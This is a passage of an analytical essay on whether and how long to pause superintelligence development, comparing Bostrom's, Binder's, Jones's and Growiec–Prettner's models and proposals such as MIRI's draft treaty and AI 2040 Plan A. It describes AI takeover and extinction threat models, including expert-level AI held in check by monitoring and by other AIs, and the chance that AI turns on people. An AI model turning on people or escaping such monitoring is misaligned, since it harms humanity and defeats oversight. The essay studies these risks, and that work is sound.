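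Longer lives without AGI would also justify a longer wait. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, a fifty-year wait would harm them less than a ten-year wait does at present death rates. In the scenario where an 80 percent risk justified a wait of 6.3 years, the wait rises to 18 years if death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old before launch, and to about 34 years if people also discount the future less.

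The best launch date varies from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worst off usually shortens the best wait. He left the impersonal view for later work, which he warned "might never get done". That view could lead to a very different wait. For a 20 percent risk that falls by about a tenth each year, Bostrom's model gives a wait of eight months when all years count equally, while Binder's gives about 30 years if the pause is sure to end.

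### Objections to counting only the living

Many readers on the forum LessWrong thought that choosing a person-affecting view decided the answer in advance. Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may deserve some weight, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He said that a wish for humanity to survive belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

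Another commenter tested how much concern for future generations matters by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years, and life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008. Near the launch date that is best for people alive today, waiting a little longer barely reduces their life expectancy, so even mild concern for later generations can move the launch by a decade. This result damages Bostrom's argument more than the general complaint about selfishness does, because the calculation keeps nearly all of his assumptions.

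Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, called the view sociopathic. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. The arithmetic partly supports him, because the simple version of the go/no-go model allows a tiny chance of very long lives to justify an enormous risk. If a launch had only a one in a hundred chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise left people with their usual 40 years, the model would still favour it at up to a 25 percent risk of extinction. Discounting weakens this result a great deal.

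Bostrom answered that governments do not give much weight to the distant future either. They spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they often leave debts to the next generation. A commenter who took his side cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the most straightforward way did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not caring at all. He thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they could all live out their lives happily.

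In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97 percent of people. A commenter raised a separate objection to the 97 percent limit on this basis, pointing out that hardly anyone would accept killing 97 percent of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that there may be moral reasons to treat a deliberate lottery differently from technological progress. His distinction is sound, although the table of limits in his paper is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

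In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer lets readers draw a bold conclusion and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom writes that his paper supports no particular policy, but its surgery analogy, which compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, encourages people to hurry. Kulveit expected readers to use the paper in much the same way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

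Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and Haggstrom thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar point from Kulveit by saying that a patient can use an analysis of the risks to make her own decision, and that working out the consequences of a choice does not settle who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not support a company acting on the results without asking anyone.

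Other commenters questioned which outcomes the model included. One argued that superintelligence controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. Any serious chance of this would lower every limit in the model. Another complained that Bostrom modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated the chance that medicine would extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine, or in preserving people after death for later revival, would justify longer waits, but noted that progress in longevity medicine had been slow and that few people choose preservation.

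A commenter worried that the pause would never end, because a model that gives a three-year wait today might give another three years when the next generation of living people ran it again. This would not happen in the basic model, because its result is a level of risk at which to launch. As long as safety research continues and life expectancy stays the same, the remaining wait gets a year shorter every year. The procrastinating leaders described earlier could keep delaying because waiting did nothing to reduce their risk.

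### What economists' planners would do

Two economic models replace the living individual with a planner who acts for humanity. Charles Jones, whose growth model produced the Empty Planet, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the planner is utilitarian, and the best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner will accept a much larger total risk.

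In a simplified calculation, suppose that the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. The planner should keep it running as long as the percentage gain in consumption is larger than the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If people now value a year of life at six years of consumption, the planner keeps the AI running until that value rises to ten.

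How soon the planner stops the AI depends on γ, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use to measure how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The planner runs the AI for 40 years, making everyone about 55 times richer, and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds less than the one before. The planner stops after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

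Jones's basic model includes neither growth without AI nor safety progress during a pause, though Houlden (2024) later explored extensions that add them. When the planner in the basic model switches the AI off, consumption stays where it is. This is in effect a permanent plateau, and it is the safe choice in the model because the model leaves out the accumulating danger described in the fifth premise of the stagnation argument.

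*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (April 2026 version), models a planner who maximizes aggregate human welfare. It focuses on scenarios in which AI takes over the main decisions in society. In the best of these, AI serves human interests and the economy grows as fast as computing hardware does. In the others, AI's goals conflict with people's, and humanity may die out immediately or much later.

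They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even if that risk was already low. If nobody could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all. That preference can be reversed only if well-being has no upper limit, so that extreme wealth can make up for the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

An upper limit on how much abundance can improve life gives a world without AI a high value compared with success. If abundance could make life at most a quarter better, no risk of extinction above 20 percent would be worth taking. Bostrom's supercluster calculation gives a world without AI little value compared with success, because it makes success almost unlimited in value even if each person is no happier than people are today.

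| Model | What it maximizes | Main result | Treatment of stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | The chance of reaching a good future | Launch when the proportional gain in safety equals the background hazard | Endless waiting fails because other dangers eventually destroy humanity; a yearly chance of permanence can be added to the hazard |
| Bostrom | The length and quality of life of people alive today | Usually a short wait, preferably after AGI exists | Never launching leaves people with normal lifespans; the equations omit the chance that a pause becomes permanent |
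| Jones | A utilitarian planner's total welfare | The time to run AI depends heavily on how fast consumption loses value | Growth ends when the AI stops, and the plateau is safe |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Aggregate human welfare | Pay a lot to reduce extinction risk, and perhaps forgo AI | Forgoing AI is one of the planner's options |

Growiec and Prettner's call for more safety research is easier to accept than a pause because it does not require agreement about how valuable a plateau would be. In the example for Binder's rule with a 1 percent chance each year that the pause becomes permanent, the best pause raised the chance of success from 80 to 83 percent. If extra research made the launch risk fall twice as fast, the best pause would still last about seven years, but the chance of success would be 88 percent.

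## What progress-studies and existential-risk writers conclude about pausing AI

Writers who argue about pausing AI disagree about most of the inputs to these models, and hardly any of them estimate how likely a pause is to become permanent. The clearest warnings that a slowdown could lead to permanent stagnation come from people who also think AI could destroy the world, rather than from progress-studies writers.

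### Lost growth and lost leads

Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that the United States should accelerate AI development to keep its lead and should leave the work in private hands, according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). He reasoned that companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software, so nationalizing AI development would give competitors the lead.

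Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can forecast a catastrophe, because nobody is good at predicting where a radical technology will lead. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post of March 2023, he made this argument and wrote that the stasis of recent decades would end whether or not people built AI. By stasis he meant a quiet period of history, not the permanent plateau Bostrom describes.

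Cowen has since challenged people who fear AI to make forecasts that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he gets from people worried about safety is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. The challenge is a reasonable test of claims about growth but a poor test of claims about extinction, because chip makers could prosper until the catastrophe and nobody would be alive afterward to collect on a bet that it would happen.

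James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, goes further in *AI acceleration*, concluding that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". He relies on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. In his example, people who take ten steps towards safe AI in five years spend less time exposed to danger than people who take the same steps in twenty.

This leaves out transition risk, the danger of the steps themselves. Suppose each step has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and other dangers add 0.1 percent a year. The chance of survival is 81.3 percent if people take five years and 80.1 percent if they take twenty. If haste raised the risk of each step to just 2.2 percent, the chance of survival on the five-year route would fall to 79.7 percent, lower than on the twenty-year route.

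Pethokoukis also argues that rich, technologically advanced countries can deal with problems as they arise. He says a slowdown would leave people poorer and less resilient, but does not claim that they could never resume progress. He acknowledges that Charles Jones reached a more cautious conclusion about AI. He views targeted regulation more favourably than a broad slowdown.

Jason Crawford is more conciliatory. In *Towards a philosophy of safety* (2022), he treats safety as a part of progress that people achieve through deliberate work. Someone with this view could support or oppose a particular pause.

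None of these arguments depends on permanent stagnation. Even a pause that ends on time means losing lives and income, which is reason enough to oppose it if AI is fairly safe. But those losses are limited, so Cowen and Pethokoukis would need a different argument to persuade someone who thinks AI has a large chance of killing everyone.

### Whether anyone wins the race

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made an early case for delay in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought many people who feared AI had dismissed a slowdown as impossible without examining the idea. She argued that societies have held back other valuable technologies without a world government, and that competition gives a country a reason to hurry only if the winner benefits.

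That last condition can determine whether racing is the better choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country values winning the race safely at 100, a rival's safe victory at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. If it races, it has an even chance of winning, so a safe outcome is worth 70 on average. At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth about 67 and standing aside at most 40. But if a race would make catastrophe 50 percent likely, and an unopposed rival would take enough care to reduce this to 10 percent, racing is worth 35 and standing aside 36.

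Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar point about treaties in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Scher argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop, so Cowen's argument about competitors is persuasive only to governments that don't believe it.

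Grace also wants better visions of a good near future without advanced AI. One example would be longer lives through ordinary medicine, which by Bostrom's calculations would also make people more willing to wait for advanced AI.

### Scott Alexander and the 2023 debate

In 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an account of the online debate about pausing AI. He found that nobody defended a simple six-month halt, although thousands of people had signed an open letter that spring calling for a pause at least that long. Participants were more interested in other designs. A surgical pause would begin just before AI became dangerous and last no longer than the leading developers' head start. A regulatory pause would last until governments had an agency to approve new systems, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A total stop would leave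 no route to approval.

Alexander thought a regulatory pause might last longer than a total stop, because many industries stay heavily regulated forever and few people complain. He pointed to American nuclear power and to San Francisco, where officials approve hardly any new housing. If AI regulators behaved this way, he expected AI to be safe, but he also expected them to slow progress by orders of magnitude or stop it completely.

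Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent. Without AI, he thought there was at least a 50 percent chance of extinction or severe decline within a century. He considered engineered pandemics the most likely cause of such an outcome, followed by some combination of stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates. He was still willing to consider a pause, because he thought a short, carefully designed one could make AI much safer without adding much to the other dangers.

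These beliefs are consistent under Binder's rule. A 50 percent chance per century is about 0.7 percent a year. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by about a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 11 years. If only half of the disasters Alexander feared would be permanent, it should wait about 20.

One reader followed the links Alexander gave as evidence of decline and found little support for his estimate. One linked article was about slower scientific advance, not collapse. Another was Alexander's own essay on population, in which he argued that falling birth rates were less threatening than some people believed. Ord's estimates are also much lower. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty over the next century. If that were the only other danger, the best wait in the same example would be about 41 years.

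Alexander expected a pause to end eventually because computers keep getting cheaper. An online tool predicted transformative AI in 2040, and he could not push that date beyond 2070 even with drastic restrictions on computing. But the housing example made him less confident, because people a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California could almost stop building homes without a police state. He thought governments might likewise slow chips and algorithms so much that civilization lost its ability to advance before anyone could train powerful AI on a laptop. He considered this more likely than a global police state.

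Barnett replied that a housing ban can work despite exceptions, while an AI ban in the United States would fail if someone could train the same system in Switzerland. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary regulation could stop AI everywhere, but it is weaker if most countries adopt the same regulations, as many have done with human germline editing.

Holly Elmore, who was leading protests against AI companies, asked Alexander to consider that nobody may ever learn to make AI safe. That possibility is a hard problem for anyone who expects civilization to decline without AI. Binder's rule would favour launching immediately if research could not reduce the 20 percent risk. Elmore wanted a long pause partly because it would keep people alive if nobody learned to make AI safe. Her reason is stronger if the decline Alexander fears is unlikely.

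One participant in the debate concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expected AI to be safe opposed a pause, and most pessimists seemed willing to accept evidence that a particular system was safe. Some advocates of longer halts want more than such evidence.

### Treaties that could last for decades

The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want has no end date, but it might end once genetically enhanced people could help build superintelligence safely. How long this would take depends on how many enhanced people the work requires.

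In the discussion of *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's announcement of its Plan A scenario, a reader argued that enhancing human intelligence was the best use for extra time. One of the scenario's co-authors replied by distinguishing a small group of unusually gifted children from raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations, which he thought almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even after 60. A treaty kept in force until the whole world was enhanced would last until at least the mid-2080s, when the United Nations expects the world's population to peak. Waiting for a small group would take much less time, since children born in 2035 would be 25 in 2060.

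The author also worried that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. The reader thought most of them would want to prevent this. Nobody has evidence about how such people would behave, so enhancement could shorten a halt without making it any safer to end.

Researchers at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last for decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Since nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve, they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten.

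They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify stopping. Suppose that a thirty-year halt reduced this chance to 1 percent and that other extinction risks totaled 0.1 percent a year. If permanent stagnation is worth nothing, the halt would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 6 percent. Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would forgo useful AI, open some routes to authoritarian rule and impose costs on industry. They do not list permanent stagnation, although it could determine whether a halt is worthwhile if the extinction risk is as low as 10 percent.

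A few writers would go further. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* presents not building AGI, or AI that matches human abilities, as an obvious, though difficult, way to avoid its existential risks. If people followed this advice forever, they would have to reach technological maturity without AGI.

### What would end each slowdown

Some recent proposals guard against permanent stagnation by setting conditions for ending a halt. Others limit what a halt would stop, so that progress could continue even if the halt lasted much longer than planned.

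| Proposal | What it would hold back | What would end the restriction | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely, and strong public support | AI short of superintelligence |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement (November 2025) | Large new training runs and research towards superintelligence | Conditions still open to negotiation, such as years of success in safety research | Existing models, small training runs and specialized AI |
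| *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) | Superintelligence, until about 2040 | Great confidence that AI is safe | Research by AI as capable as top human experts, and very fast growth |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | Nothing immediately | No halt to end | All current work, while governments prepare the means to slow it |

The Statement on Superintelligence is a short public appeal that tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban has no end date, and the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether these conditions were met. Meeting both wouldn't require a government to lift the ban. The statement's promoters cited a poll in which 64 percent of people backed this approach and 5 percent preferred the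 status quo.

Each added condition for lifting a ban makes a long ban more likely. If the world had an 80 percent chance of meeting each condition by 2060, independently of the others, it would have a 64 percent chance of meeting two and only a 33 percent chance of meeting five. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and other problems before lifting restrictions. *Pausing AI is progress* similarly argues that people should not rush to build superintelligence as soon as they know how to align it, because even an aligned system could take away human agency.

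These concerns are serious, but they make the end of a pause depend on political questions that people may never settle. A treaty could limit this danger by requiring governments to renew it separately for each purpose. A ban adopted to prevent extinction would then expire once governments had dealt with that risk, unless they agreed to extend it for other reasons.

### What the draft agreement would leave running

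The draft agreement would prohibit new training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Many recent models exceed the upper limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for its R1 model. People could still use existing models, and the agreement would exempt safe, specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

The effect of a pause on stagnation would depend heavily on how generous these exceptions were. Readers of one of Alexander's posts argued about AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. One thought that a halt ten years earlier would have prevented it, while another replied that such narrow AI need not be stopped. A limit based on computing power applies to narrow and general AI alike. The protein model ESM3 (2024) took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train, by its developers'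 count, so it would have needed an exception.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better AI methods, because a ban on large training runs alone would soon fail. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, a training run that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 2 × 10¹⁹, far below either limit.

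The research ban makes the halt more effective but the restart harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. After thirty years, most of them would have retired or spent most of their careers on something else. The agreement would, however, preserve the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues considered shutting these down, which would give other countries a decade or more to stop anyone who broke the agreement. Keeping them makes cheating easier, but it means the world won't have to rebuild the industry when the halt ends.

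The council in charge would start with only the United States and China as members, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the rules. That would make it easier to resume work if both governments wanted to. But if a change needed the consent of both, either could keep the restrictions in place.

Companies would also have a strong commercial incentive to press for an end to the agreement. Scher compares it with the treaty that banned ozone-destroying chemicals, whose market was worth roughly 10 billion dollars. Nvidia's shares were worth 4 trillion dollars when he spoke. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because it sets the size of a market against the value of a company, but he is surely right that far more money is at stake in AI. That makes an agreement harder to reach and less likely to last forever.

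### A slowdown with very fast growth

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments delay superintelligence by about ten years from 2030, when it would have arrived without their intervention. The United States and China place their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, then jointly raise the permitted level of AI. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems roughly as capable as the best human experts, and these systems spend the following years working on safety and other problems.

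The proposal's strongest protection against stagnation is the continued growth of the AI workforce. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause on superintelligence could continue indefinitely if nobody solved the alignment problem, but the number of AI workers would keep doubling once or twice a year. Research would then no longer depend on the size of the human population, which removes the ceiling on technology in Jones's model. Governments could therefore refuse to build superintelligence for centuries without causing a plateau.

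In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander presents the plan as an answer to people who want faster growth. If Cowen wants double-digit growth in the 2030s, Alexander writes, the plan offers triple-digit growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Even so, countries in the scenario would let robots and computing grow at most fourfold each year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, predicts that the cap on robots will slow the economy significantly, though fourfold annual growth still adds up to about a thousandfold increase in five years.

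All this assumes that people can control expert-level AI before they know how to align superintelligence. The plan relies on guarded data centres, constant monitoring and other AIs that watch for suspicious behaviour. If governments found expert-level AI too dangerous, they would have to stop development at a lower level of capability, and people would again have to do much of the research themselves. The pause would then be much closer to MIRI's proposal, with a real risk of stagnation if it lasted into a long population decline.

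Alexander comes closest of these writers to describing a permanent plateau. He fears that too much resistance to technology can trap a civilization in pessimism and zero-sum thinking that is nearly impossible to escape. But when he discusses Plan A, he worries more that the agreement would collapse before achieving anything. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A secret project using 1.5 percent of a country's chips might also produce a decisive military advantage after somewhat more than a decade.

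He adds that the danger from nuclear war, pandemics and falling birth rates grows while people wait, even as AI becomes safer. He thinks these dangers allow a somewhat longer delay than the risk of collapse does, but still "decades and not centuries". Once people had trustworthy AI to control nuclear weapons and similar threats, he would accept waiting until 2100 for superintelligence.

The plan also has a safeguard against a sudden race. If the agreement collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres they had built under it, so that nobody could use the extra computing to develop superintelligence faster. By then the economy would depend on those machines, since only 8 percent of Americans would have paid jobs. Destroying them would be a severe shock, so governments might refuse to do it even if the agreement collapsed.

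### Objections from people who expect slower progress

Several of Alexander's readers objected that his plan assumes AI is about to transform the economy. Alexander wrote that if AI were going to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he would be wrong about everything and the plan would hardly matter. One reader disagreed, arguing that the plan would then delay useful inventions for no benefit while fertility and productivity declined, and would weaken the best remedy for both.

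If AI is less dangerous than Alexander thinks, it may also be less able to replace human researchers, so a long slowdown would not necessarily cause permanent stagnation. But people would still lose years of progress and gain little safety in return. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that he thinks the plan would still work if AI's economic effects were much smaller over the medium term.

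Another reader would support international restrictions if AI raised annual economic growth above 10 percent, pushed unemployment above 20 percent, or produced a security threat much worse than any so far. Waiting for one of these conditions would prevent governments from slowing an ordinary technology by mistake. But the restrictions would come too late if researchers built a dangerous system inside a laboratory before it had much effect on the economy.

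Another complaint was that the officials who set the limit on AI could keep it low to create scarcity and then profit from selling permits. This could happen even if governments only regulated data centres, whereas Tabarrok feared that a world government would block inventions to protect its power. Abuse of the limit would be harder if the reasons for not raising it were made public and it rose automatically unless both governments objected.

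Some people argue more broadly that civilization needs AI because it is already heading for extinction from other causes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once suggested that the alternative to making AI go well was to wait for an asteroid. Ord estimates the chance of an asteroid causing an existential catastrophe at only one in a million per century. This argument is therefore convincing only if man-made dangers are large and other technologies cannot reduce them. Critics of a pause have not shown that both are true.

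The gradual spread of existing AI would also soften the effects of a short pause. According to Sloan, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark often says that existing AI could keep businesses and researchers busy for decades. For the same reason, a researcher Reed interviewed was not very worried that a pause would stop economic growth.

### The companies' call for an option to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help create ways to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier," called for preparation rather than an immediate pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and object only to a much faster explosion in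 its abilities. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

Preparing for a pause carries little direct risk of stagnation because it doesn't stop any development. It would also let governments wait for better evidence before using their powers. But tools such as chip tracking would make a later ban easier to enforce and perhaps easier to extend. Legislators could reduce the risk of an extended ban by including an expiry date in any slowdown order from the start.

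*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had established shared safety standards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who doubt that they can slow safely alone and want governments and rivals to impose restraint. The kind of slowdown Pachocki described would have a natural end if the companies agreed on the standards in advance.

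Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Outside evaluators could help end a slowdown as well as start one, because the public might trust their judgement that a system was safe more than a company's.

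*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* also favours slowing progress over stopping it. A slowdown would make stagnation less likely to become permanent, because researchers would keep their skills and no government would have to make the frightening decision to restart. But slow progress could still lead to a dangerous system if safety research fell behind.

### How much stagnation risk each view can accept

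The break-even formula used earlier helps explain why these writers weigh permanence so differently. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people, and that even Plan A would have about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe without the plan is 50 percent, the plan is worthwhile as long as its chance of causing a worthless plateau is below about 41 percent. He puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at only 5 to 20 percent.

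Alexander's 2023 estimates give a much stricter limit. If a ten-year pause halved his 20 percent risk and other dangers stayed at 0.7 percent a year, the pause would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 5 percent. Someone closer to Yudkowsky and Soares might expect a fifty-year halt to reduce the risk from 95 to 50 percent. With other dangers at 0.1 percent a year, they could accept an 89 percent chance of permanence. The risk reductions in both cases are invented, but for people who are nearly certain that AI would kill everyone, possible permanent stagnation would be a weak argument against pausing under almost any plausible figures.

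| Writer | View of a plateau | View of AI catastrophe | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen | Argues from lost competition, and thinks the recent stasis will end anyway | Doubts that anyone can forecast it | Faster development by private companies |
| James Pethokoukis | Fears a poorer and less resilient society, without claiming that stagnation would be permanent | Thinks faster progress may reduce the danger | Acceleration, with targeted regulation |
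| Scott Alexander | Fears that stopping technology could trap civilization; in 2023 gave a world without AI at least a 50% chance of extinction or severe decline within a century | About 20% in 2023 | Plan A, with a delay of decades at most |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Would allow an indefinite pause, but at a level of AI that keeps growth very fast | More likely than not under current conditions; about 15% with Plan A | A verified agreement between the United States and China |
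| Katja Grace | Thinks people could thrive in the near term without advanced AI | Serious enough to justify delay | Slowing AI, including by means short of a global treaty |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Reject it as a goal and want superintelligence eventually | Almost certain with present methods | A treaty of unlimited duration, and human enhancement |
| Scher and colleagues | Do not list it among the drawbacks of their agreement | Consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable | A global halt, possibly for decades, with exceptions for specialized AI |
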